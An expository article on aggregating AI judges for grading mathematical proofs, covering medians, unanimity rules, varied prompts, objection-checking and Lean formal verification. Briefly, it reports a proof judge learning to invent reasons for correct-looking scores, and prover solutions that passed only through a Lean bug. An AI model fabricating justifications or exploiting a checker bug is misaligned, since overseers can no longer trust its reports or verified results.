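When judges give scores instead of pass/fail verdicts, one broken judge can distort the average. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. If each judge gives several scores, for example for accuracy and clarity, the method treats them together as one point. With a single score per judge and an odd number of judges, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

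Suppose a proof deserves 6 points. Two judges give it 6, but a program can't read the third judge's reply and records a zero. The average score is then 4, but the median is still 6. Acharya and colleagues compared 13 judges on two datasets, and the average rate of unreadable replies was 0.6% on one and 3.4% on the other. The smallest judge gave unreadable replies for 33% of one group of items.

They then deliberately corrupted some scores, for instance by setting them to zero or to random extremes. The geometric median stayed closer to the reference scores than the average did when the corruption pushed scores in a misleading direction. The average worked better when the judges were merely imprecise.

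The protection holds only while fewer than half of the judges are corrupted, so two bad judges are enough to defeat it on a panel of three. Suppose the proof deserves 0 because of a fatal flaw that two judges missed and one found, and their scores are the same 6, 6 and 0. The median is again 6, which discards the only correct grade. The average of 4 is also wrong, but it is closer. For pass/fail verdicts, the median is the majority vote, so robust averaging adds nothing to ordinary voting.

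Adding one better source of evidence has a similar limit. Shu replaced one of the seven judges' votes with the result of running a fifth of the program's tests. A single replacement can change the outcome only when the vote is 4 to 3. The panel had made 569 errors on the basic programming problems, and in 370 of them at least five judges agreed on the wrong verdict, so changing one vote could not have corrected them. Replacing a vote from the majority side raised accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%. Using the test result alone gave 87.6%, although this comparison favours the tests because the full set of tests also defined which programs were correct.

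## Other ways to combine judgements: unanimity, varied prompts and smaller parts

A majority vote can overrule the only judge that found a flaw, while under the unanimity rule one mistaken objection is enough to reject a sound proof. The better choice depends on how often a judge catches a flaw in a single reading and how often it objects by mistake.

### The arithmetic of one objection

Suppose a judge has a 40% chance of catching the flaw each time it reads a flawed proof, and a 5% chance of wrongly objecting each time it reads a sound one. The table shows the combined results of five independent readings.

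| Objections needed to reject | Flawed proofs rejected | Sound proofs passed |
|---|---|---|
| One (unanimity rule) | 92% | 77% |
| Two | 66% | 98% |
| Three (majority rule) | 32% | 99.9% |

All five readings miss the flaw with probability 0.6⁵ = 0.078, so at least one catches it 92% of the time. All five pass a sound proof with probability 0.95⁵ = 0.77. The majority rule catches fewer flaws than a single reading does, and adding readings makes it worse. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the exact change in the majority's chance of success when the number of readings grows from 2m + 1 to 2m + 3:

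C(2m+1, m) pᵐ⁺¹ (1 − p)ᵐ⁺¹ (2p − 1)

Here p is the chance that one reading succeeds, and C(2m+1, m) is the number of ways to choose m readings out of 2m + 1. The last factor is negative when p is below one half. At p = 0.4, going from three readings to five lowers the majority's chance of success from 35% to 32%.

The unanimity rule can work even if most readings miss the flaw, as long as a reading passes sound proofs more often than flawed ones. According to *Odds Law* (2026), each independent pass multiplies the odds that a proof is sound by the ratio of the two pass rates. In this example, a reading passes 95% of sound proofs and 60% of flawed ones, so each pass multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.60 = 1.58, and five passes multiply them by about 10. If 30% of the proofs are sound, a proof that passes one reading has a 40% chance of being sound, and a proof that passes all five has an 81%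 chance.

When errors overlap, requiring unanimity catches fewer extra flaws but also rejects fewer sound proofs. Suppose the judge catches half of the flaws 80% of the time and never catches the other half, so it still catches 40% on average. Rejecting a proof on any one objection among five now catches only 50% of the flaws, and a majority vote catches 47%. Suppose also that the wrong objections all fall on one tenth of the sound proofs, each of which draws an objection half the time. Unanimity then passes 90% of sound proofs instead of 77%. Grayzel's three judges often missed the same flaws, but switching them from majority to unanimity still more than halved false acceptances.

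### Whole proofs, chunks and halves

Huang and colleagues tested three ways to apply the unanimity rule with a single model:

- In the simple method, the model reads the whole proof several times with the same prompt.
- In the split method, a program cuts the proof into chunks of a few lines, and a separate call examines each chunk closely.
- In the progressive method, the model first reads the whole proof. If it finds no error, it examines each half, then each quarter, and so on. The process ends after any round that produces an objection.

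The progressive method makes few checks on proofs with obvious errors and more on those that pass the early rounds. The main version has three rounds, with at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks in total, and sets a minimum size for the parts.

On 300 olympiad proofs from IMO-GradingBench, adding more readings hardly changed the balanced F1 of majority voting, while that of the simple unanimous method improved steadily. One would expect majority voting to stay flat if the judge catches some flaws in most of its readings and others in only a few, because a majority vote makes the first group more likely to be caught and the second more likely to be missed.

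With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the progressive method raised balanced F1 from 0.780 to 0.849. The share of sound proofs that passed fell from 0.923 to 0.857, while the share of flawed proofs rejected rose from about 0.68 to 0.84. Figures for the full benchmark were similar. In the earlier example of 1,000 proofs, 300 of them sound, the progressive method would cut the flawed proofs that pass from about 240 to 129, but about 20 fewer sound proofs would pass.

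Seven independent checks, each as good as a full reading, would have passed almost no flawed proofs and only 57% of the sound ones. Both effects were much smaller in practice, as expected from a model that tends to repeat its errors. Some of the rejected proofs that were counted as sound may have been flawed, since human graders had missed critical errors in some of the proofs they passed. Weaker models improved more at catching flaws but also rejected more sound proofs.

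Huang and colleagues also used the judge to guide a solver. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a proof, checked it and revised it until it passed. On the six problems of the 2025 IMO, it scored 13 of 42 points without checking, 17 with twelve readings of the whole proof, and 22 with a four-round progressive check. The progressive check used about 985,000 tokens, compared with 1.31 million for the twelve readings and 129,000 for no checking. The result is promising, but the test was very small. Two problems account for all of the improvement, and the score on a third fell from 6 to 4 with both kinds of checking.

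### When smaller parts do not help

Mahdavi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about dividing a proof. In their test, GPT-OSS-120B split each proof into steps, then judged each step with that step highlighted. A proof passed only if every step did. On the ProofBench proofs, precision rose from 74% to 89%, but recall fell from 79% to 36%. These figures imply that false acceptances fell from about 26 to 4, while false rejections rose from about 20 to 60.

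The number of checks could explain much of the difference. A judge that wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps will pass only 36% of sound proofs with twenty steps. Huang and colleagues limited the number of checks and used larger parts. They also counted only proofs with full marks as sound, while Mahdavi and colleagues included proofs that had lost a point. If a judge objects to a small omission in such a proof, Huang and colleagues would count the objection as correct, and Mahdavi and colleagues would count it as a mistake.

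Judging step by step may also have worked mainly by applying a stricter standard. A very strict prompt produced a similar trade of recall for precision when GPT-OSS-120B read whole ProofBench proofs, with 95% precision and 26% recall.

A strict judge may reject more correct solutions as problems get harder. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) describes a strict judge that passed at most 5.2% of wrong solutions on three sets of problems. It passed 86.7% of correct solutions to grade-school problems, 60.8% on MATH-500 and 25.0% on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Solution length did not account for the drop, and the paper gives no other explanation. A rule tuned on easy problems could therefore reject most correct solutions to hard ones.

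### One model with eight prompts

Naik and colleagues used a single model and varied its instructions. They first looked for prompts that would get GPT-OSS-120B to find the errors in 140 flawed olympiad proofs. A coding agent wrote and revised the prompts. To check that the judge had found the right error, they compared its objection with a description that GPT-5 Mini had written with access to a correct proof and a marking scheme.

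Twelve prompts together found 137 of the 140 errors. The strictest prompt, which instructed the model to assume that a proof was wrong until fully convinced, found 108 by itself. Other prompts set narrower tasks, such as looking for small counterexamples to every lemma in the proof. Another used the judges' tendency to fill gaps silently. It instructed the model to repair the proof, and to fail any proof that needed a specific repair.

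Some of these prompts rejected as many as 37% of sound proofs, so requiring all twelve to pass would have been far too strict. The team ran a second search for a combination of prompts and a voting threshold. The result makes 12 calls to one model with 8 different prompts. A general grading prompt runs five times, and seven specialised prompts run once each. The specialised prompts include these tasks:

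- find the first invalid step
- compare what the problem asks for with what the proof establishes
- check the conditions of every theorem the proof uses
- apply standards specific to geometry, number theory or another field

A proof passes if at least 8 of the 12 calls accept it, so five rejections are enough to fail it. This is stricter than a majority but much more lenient than unanimity, and it gives the general prompt a lot of weight. The five general calls can fail a proof on their own, but if they all accept it, it fails only when at least five of the seven specialised calls reject it. A flaw that only one specialised prompt can detect will usually get through.

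On ProofBench, the combination raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and the share of proofs on which it gave the same verdict three times from 76.8% to 92.0%. The other small models improved too, although the team had tuned the prompts only with GPT-OSS-120B. On IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B with the combination missed 14% of flawed proofs and rejected 14% of sound ones. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort missed 5% of flawed proofs but rejected more sound ones.

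The improvement evidently came from giving the model different tasks in separate calls, since neither of two controls matched it. Naik and colleagues ran the best single prompt 12 times and chose the most favourable threshold afterwards, but this still did worse than the varied prompts. They also merged all the instructions into one long prompt, which did about as well as an ordinary prompt.

### Different tasks or different models

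This combination gives one model several different tasks. It may work better than a mixed panel, which usually gives different models the same task, when those models tend to overlook the same mistake. If the problem is to minimise 1/x + 4/y, for example, a prompt that asks whether both inequalities can be equalities at the same point would direct any judge to the mistake behind the wrong answer of 8. The tasks have to differ in substance, because Kohli found that rewording one question barely changed how much the judges' errors overlapped.

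Varied tasks can't supply knowledge that a model lacks. If a model has learned a theorem incorrectly, it may repeat the error under all eight prompts, but a model from another maker might have learned the correct version. Giving different tasks to different models would make sense, but neither Naik and colleagues nor Grayzel tested this.

Sheng and colleagues also gave each of their judges for inequality problems a different task. Besides the judges for particular cases and logical gaps, one looks for careless approximations, one looks for wrong arithmetic, and one checks the final answer. A solution has to pass all five. The approximation judge matched human labels on 96% of a development set, and the answer judge matched 100%. The arithmetic judge, which turns calculations into short programs and runs them, matched only 71%, but it had little effect on the final scores because it rejected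 only about 7% of the test solutions.

Narrow definitions of an error can reduce arbitrary objections, so a unanimity rule rejects fewer correct solutions. However, the judges can miss errors that fit none of the definitions. The solution that tries three values of x would fail the check for particular cases. A solution that reaches the right answer with a false theorem might pass all five judges if the logical-gap judge accepted the theorem.

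A simpler approach divides grading into two checks. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) wanted to compare the style of correct proofs, so they first used GPT-OSS-120B to filter out incorrect ones. The model compared each final answer with the reference answer, then checked whether every step followed from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. To test the filter, they compared its verdicts with GPT-5.4's on 200 solutions, and people settled the disagreements. By this measure the filter was right 93.5% of the time, but mistakes that both models made would have gone unnoticed because people reviewed only the disagreements.

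Without the filter, the five most accurate models lost points on 18 of 20 measures of style, because their proofs competed with wrong solutions that were short and simple. Results were similar when the researchers checked only the final answer, so the second part of the filter was also necessary.

### Choosing the members of a unanimous panel

Database queries allow a cleaner test of unanimity than proofs do, because a computer can run a query and check the result. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) had six open-weight models each write one query for each of 82 requests to an online shop's database. A query counted as correct if it gave the same results as a human-written query on ten different versions of the database. The same six models then judged all 492 queries without running them, and the researchers tried every possible panel of one to six judges.

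Each panel's score was the share of correct queries it passed minus the share of wrong queries it passed. The best single judge scored just under 0.4, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.70. The best unanimous pairs and trios scored slightly higher. Some single judges passed nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Panels of four or five passed few wrong queries, but they also passed fewer correct ones.

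Panels of the same size varied considerably in performance, and those with the two strongest models were often among the best. The best panel also depended on which model had written the queries. Most of these models wrote correct queries for nearly every request, so the rates for wrong queries are based on a small part of the data. Ullah and Serwadda did not test a majority rule, so their results do not show whether unanimity was the best choice.

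A missing verdict can also decide the outcome. Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *Viva La Vida*, built a system that tried to solve an open problem about sending messages over an unreliable channel. Three judges from different makers had to approve a proof unanimously, and the system treated an error or unreadable reply as a rejection. Twelve attempts reached the judges, but in ten of them the Claude judge returned no usable verdict, so the proof could not have passed however good it was. The system recorded the missing verdicts like real rejections, and the runs appeared to finish normally.

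This problem grows with the number of readings. Acharya and colleagues found two rates of unreadable replies, and even at the lower rate of 0.6%, a rule that requires 64 passes would reject about a third of sound proofs for this reason alone. A system can avoid this by recording missing verdicts separately and asking the judge again.

Unanimity did seem to prevent some mistakes. In three of the twelve cases, the Gemini judge approved a claimed solution to the open problem and the GPT judge rejected it. A majority rule would also have blocked all three, because no other judge approved them. No expert reviewed these proofs, and Xu and colleagues did not test whether a second reading by Gemini would have been enough to block them.

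### Checking the objections

The unanimity rule treats every objection as equally good. The research system in *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) instead combines the content of several reviews. It merges objections that describe the same problem, keeps the rest, and rejects the proof if any objection identifies a specific fatal error. General statements that the proof looks correct do not cancel such an objection, however many reviewers make them.

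Another option is to have a model check whether each objection is valid. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when training a model to write and judge proofs. They had noticed that a judge could learn to give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the reasons for it, so they trained a second judge to decide whether the errors in a review were real and justified the score.

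The two judges can label new proofs without human graders. The first judge reviews a proof many times. Whenever a review reports an error, the second judge evaluates that review several times, and the majority verdict decides whether the review is valid. If enough of the reviews that gave the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no valid objection remains, the proof counts as correct. Unclear cases go to a person or are dropped from the dataset. Shao and colleagues used these labels alone in their last two rounds of training and report that the labels agreed well with experts.

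In the earlier example, suppose the second stage confirms 90% of real objections and 20% of mistaken ones. Five independent readings would then reject 89% of flawed proofs, down from 92%, and pass 95% of sound ones, up from 77%. The majority rule works well here because deciding whether an objection is valid is easier than finding the error. It won't help if the second judge accepts the same false step as the first.

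### What sixty-four checks cost

For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues used a much larger search. Their model wrote 64 proofs of each problem and reviewed each proof 64 times, for a total of 4,096 reviews before any revision. The system then took the 64 proofs with the highest average scores, paired each with eight reviews, mostly ones that reported errors, and produced a revised proof from each of the 512 pairs. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 reviews or after 16 rounds. If each revised proof also gets 64 reviews, a round requires 32,768 reviews.

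Experts who graded the final proofs found that the model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam. The solved problems all had proofs that passed 64 out of 64 reviews. If the reviews were independent, a judge would have to wrongly object no more than about once in 600 readings for 90% of sound proofs to pass all 64. Passing is easier in this system because the model can revise a proof in response to an objection, even a mistaken one, until the objection no longer arises.

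### Matching the rule to the use

If a solver can easily make more attempts, a filter for proofs should usually require unanimity, or reject a proof after one confirmed objection. In the example where 30% of proofs are sound, a solver would need about 3.5 attempts on average before one passed all five readings, and that proof would have an 81% chance of being sound. If there is only one proof of a new theorem, rejecting it because of a mistaken objection could be much worse, so a person should review a disputed proof or the objection should be checked again.

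Ranking models by how many sound proofs they write requires a rule that separates sound proofs from flawed ones equally well for every model. Let a be the share of sound proofs that a rule passes and b the share of flawed proofs it passes. If a and b are the same for two models, the difference between their measured pass rates is (a − b) times the true difference. With the five readings described at the start, a true difference of 10 percentage points would appear as 3.2 points under the majority rule and 7.0 under unanimity, compared with 3.5 for a single reading.

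A strict rule can still rank models unfairly if their writing styles differ. When Petrov and colleagues strongly urged models to write concisely, the median model's accuracy fell by 10.9 percentage points, partly because the models left out important steps. Such a ranking reflects how much a model writes down as well as what it can prove. Anyone using unanimity to rank models should check a sample of each model's rejected proofs.

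The average score or the share of passing votes is again better than unanimity for choosing among several attempts at one problem. Shao and colleagues ranked proofs by average score during their search and used unanimity only to decide when to stop.

Partial credit also requires an average or a median. Suppose a proof deserves 4 points and gets 2, 4, 4, 4 and 5 from five readings. The median is 4 and the average is 3.8. Applying the unanimity rule to grades would give the lowest, 2, and further readings could only lower it.

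## Where a formal proof checker can replace the judges

Panels vote on whether a proof is valid because any judge can overlook a false step. A proof assistant removes this problem by using a small program, called the kernel, to check that each step follows from the definitions, the rules of logic and earlier theorems. The user writes both the statement and the proof in a formal language. Most of the recent work with AI uses the proof assistant Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib.

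A formal proof checker rejects a proof with a gap, however convincing it looks. Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem, and whether a correct proof is clear and useful.

### One statement in Lean

The earlier problem was to minimise 1/x + 4/y for positive x and y with x + y = 1. In Lean, the claim that the minimum is 9 could look like this:

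```
theorem minimum_is_nine :
    (∀ x y : ℝ, 0 < x → 0 < y → x + y = 1 → 9 ≤ 1 / x + 4 / y) ∧
    (∃ x y : ℝ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ x + y = 1 ∧ 1 / x + 4 / y = 9)
```

The first line after the name is the claim that the expression is at least 9 for all real numbers x and y that meet the conditions. The second is the claim that some such x and y make it equal to 9. The kernel would reject the solution that tried three values of x, because it proves the second line, with x = 1/3 and y = 2/3, but not the first. It would also reject the solution that gave 8, because with 8 in place of 9 the first line can be proved, but no x and y satisfy the second.

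Suppose the translator leaves out the second line and writes ℕ, the natural numbers, instead of ℝ. Two positive whole numbers add up to at least 2, so no x and y meet the conditions. A statement whose conditions can't be met is trivially true (logicians call it vacuous), so this one would stay true if the 9 became a million.

A smaller slip can make the statement false. On paper, writing "x and y are at least 0" does little harm, because 1/0 has no value and a reader will exclude zero. Lean defines division by zero as zero, so with x = 1 and y = 0 the expression equals 1, and Lean would accept a proof that the minimum is 1.

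### Errors in formal benchmarks

Such mistakes are common in the datasets that developers use to test theorem-proving models. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 findings, 398 of which came with mechanical proof of a defect, such as a counterexample or a set of conditions that nothing can satisfy.

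Neither number is an error rate, because the audit counted copies of the same benchmark separately and many findings are only warnings, including 1,518 about possible division by zero. The defects were also concentrated in ProverBench, which has only 325 problems but accounted for 208 of the 398 and all 199 flagged axioms. Lean accepts an axiom as true without proof, so a model can "solve" a problem by citing an axiom that states the answer.

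Defects in formal statements can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove. Two models that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected versions. Weakened statements can raise scores. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof for one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems because the formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistranslation before.

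The software around the kernel can fail too. A bug in older versions of Lean let one command report success when the kernel had not checked a proof, and at least three published solutions from the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on that bug. Lean's developers have fixed it, and a separate program now checks that submitted proofs use only axioms from a restricted list.

### Proving an answer before rewarding it

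Translation errors also limit how well Lean can check final answers. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained models on competition problems without using the known answers. The model attempts each problem eight times, and the most common answer becomes the candidate. Other models translate the problem and the candidate into a formal statement and search for a proof. If Lean accepts a proof, the attempts that gave this answer earn a reward.

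Answers that passed the Lean pipeline were correct 84.5% of the time, compared with 75.9% for a model judge, but the pipeline's recall was lower, at 88.0% compared with 96.1%. A working kernel doesn't accept proofs of false statements, so a wrong answer should pass only if the formal statement differs from the problem. The researchers also attribute the errors to the steps before the proof check. Failure to find a proof is weaker evidence than success, since the search may have run out of time on a correct answer.

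When no proof was found during training, one version of the method fell back on voting and rewarded the most common answer. For all three models tested, this version had worse average results than majority voting with no proof check.

### Judges of the translation

Checking a translation is a smaller task than checking a proof, and model judges seem to do it fairly well. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade Lean translations of university-level statements on a scale from 0 to 10. A translation passed if Lean could process it and both judges gave it at least 9.

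The researchers compared the panel with the majority of three human reviewers on 59 translations by Aristotle. Six did not compile in Lean, so they needed no judge. The panel and the human majority agreed on 48 of the other 53, or 90.6% (91.5% if all 59 are counted). The panel passed 46 translations, of which the human majority accepted 44. It rejected seven, of which the human majority considered three faithful. The panel's passes were therefore more trustworthy than its rejections, though seven rejections is a very small sample.

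The second judge made little difference. Across all the systems tested, GPT-5.2 passed 1,326 translations and Gemini also passed 1,309 of them, so dropping Gemini would have changed only 17 verdicts.

One of the harder cases concerns a nonempty set of square matrices that is closed under products and inverses. The textbook statement is that such a set contains the identity matrix, with the implicit assumption that its matrices are invertible. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the formal statement is false: the set containing only the zero matrix meets its conditions but does not contain the identity. GPT-5.2 gave this translation 6 and Gemini gave it 10. The human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2, which suggests that people also need to know Lean's conventions to grade translations.

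A model that revises its translation until it compiles in Lean can end up with one that no longer matches the problem. Showing GPT-5.2 Lean's error messages raised the share of translations that compiled by 49 percentage points on average, but the judges rejected translations accounting for 22 of those points. Human reviewers confirmed 54 of 67 such rejections for the full system.

The judges' rejections become less useful as translators improve. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a review by two models, one of them Opus 5.5 itself, found real translation errors in only four. Rejections are less often right when bad translations are rare, just as precision falls when correct proofs are rare. If a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones, 79% of its rejections are right when 30% of the translations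 are bad, but only 8% are right when 1% are bad.

Asking judges to find specific kinds of error produced many more false alarms. On 92 problems that Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose because their labels were known, GPT-5.2 flagged 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its flags were correct. That may be good enough for choosing which statements an expert should read first.

Lean can do some of this judging instead. If two people or models have translated the same problem separately, a program can try to prove that each version implies the other. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 183 pairs of accepted translations and proved 113 equivalent, leaving 70 undecided. Two equivalent translations can still share a mistake, so at least one of them needs independent confirmation. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) notes that such methods need a reference statement in formal language, which a new problem usually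 lacks.

Another check is to try special cases. The instructions for an AI audit in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) suggest testing definitions on simple examples and trying to prove or disprove special cases of each theorem. In the minimum problem, looking for one pair of natural numbers that meets the conditions would immediately expose the vacuous version.

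### What Lean settled in autumn 2026

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture using a research system that ran a non-public Anthropic model. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) includes a complete Lean version of the proof. The conjecture concerns polynomials of degree d whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose values lie between 0 and 1. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), if such a polynomial has constant variance, then some variable has an influence of at least 1/poly(d), where poly(d) is some fixed polynomial in d. A variable's influence measures how much the polynomial's value changes when that variable flips.

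Lean checked whether the proof establishes the formal theorem, so no panel has to vote on that. A reader still has to check that the theorem's bound depends only on d. If a mistranslation let the bound depend on n as well, the statement would be easy to prove. The influences of all n variables add up to at least the variance, so at least one influence is at least the variance divided by n.

According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), Jim Halverson also checked this proof, and the physicist Phiala Shanahan examined its Lean version. Four researchers who had earlier proved a special case were studying the argument and preparing a shorter account for other mathematicians.

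The part of a formal proof that people must read can be tiny. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. To know what it proves, a reader needs only the final statement and the definitions behind it.

People can know that a theorem is true without understanding why. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, with a Lean certificate. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs released with it so far. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for years, complained that the text named earlier work without discussing its relevance. When OpenAI released its proof of the local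 smoothing conjecture later that month, it described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

### Judging proofs that are already correct

Model judges may help with clarity and usefulness. Mathlib's maintainers often send back valid proofs because they are hard to read or repeat something already in the library. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) tested whether model judges share the maintainers' preferences, using 218 pairs of proofs. Each pair contained a contributor's first submission and the revised version that Mathlib accepted.

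The judge scored each version without knowing that another existed. It could search the library, and it scored five qualities, including the clarity of the proof's structure and its use of existing results. It counted as agreeing with the reviewers if it gave the accepted version the higher total.

| Judge | Agreement with reviewers | Cost per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.8% | $1.39 |
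| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.2% | $0.19 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 70.2% | $0.14 |
| Inkling Small | 69.3% | $0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 68.7% | $0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.5% | $0.03 |

Guessing would give 50%. Claude Sonnet 5 also helped select the pairs by picking those with significant differences between versions, which could have biased the results in its favour. In one pair, the first version rebuilt a result that Mathlib already contained, and the accepted version used the existing result in one line. Every judge marked the first version down in every run.

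On other pairs, running the same judge again reversed between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts. Averaging several scores might therefore help, but Caldwell did not test this or a panel of the six judges.

### Where formal checking is not yet practical

Until recently, the main obstacle was translating a long proof into Lean, but this has changed quickly. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Meta's attempt to formalise 26 textbooks in May 2026 was full of errors. In September, a large team of Anthropic's AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November the same job took 30 hours.

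Formal proofs still cover only part of the new work. OpenAI released 372 results on October 6, and four days later *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 42% had a complete Lean certificate. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14. For results without a certificate, readers still depend on human review or blind grading by model judges.

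A certificate may also cover less than the paper it comes with. In December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture with a space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean accepted the proof for one such space, but according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the six accompanying papers state that there are infinitely many.

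Access to strong models also matters. In a single attempt, GPT-5.2 acceptably translated only about a fifth of Zhang and colleagues' textbook statements, and models built for this task did worse. The two newer models managed 83%, as graded by GPT-5.2. These figures don't include translating the proofs.

Lean is least suited to grading a proof written in ordinary language. A model that formalises the proof may fill its gaps, as some model judges do without flagging them. The finished code shows that the theorem is true, but the original proof may still deserve only 4 points out of 7. Formalisers can record what they fix. The startup Axiom Math found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while formalising the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics.

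Without such a record, someone has to compare the formal proof with the original step by step. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) uses two model judges for this, alongside a human study, on formal versions of proofs from Euclid's *Elements*. The judges score how well each formal proof covers the original's steps, keeps its structure and cites the same earlier results.
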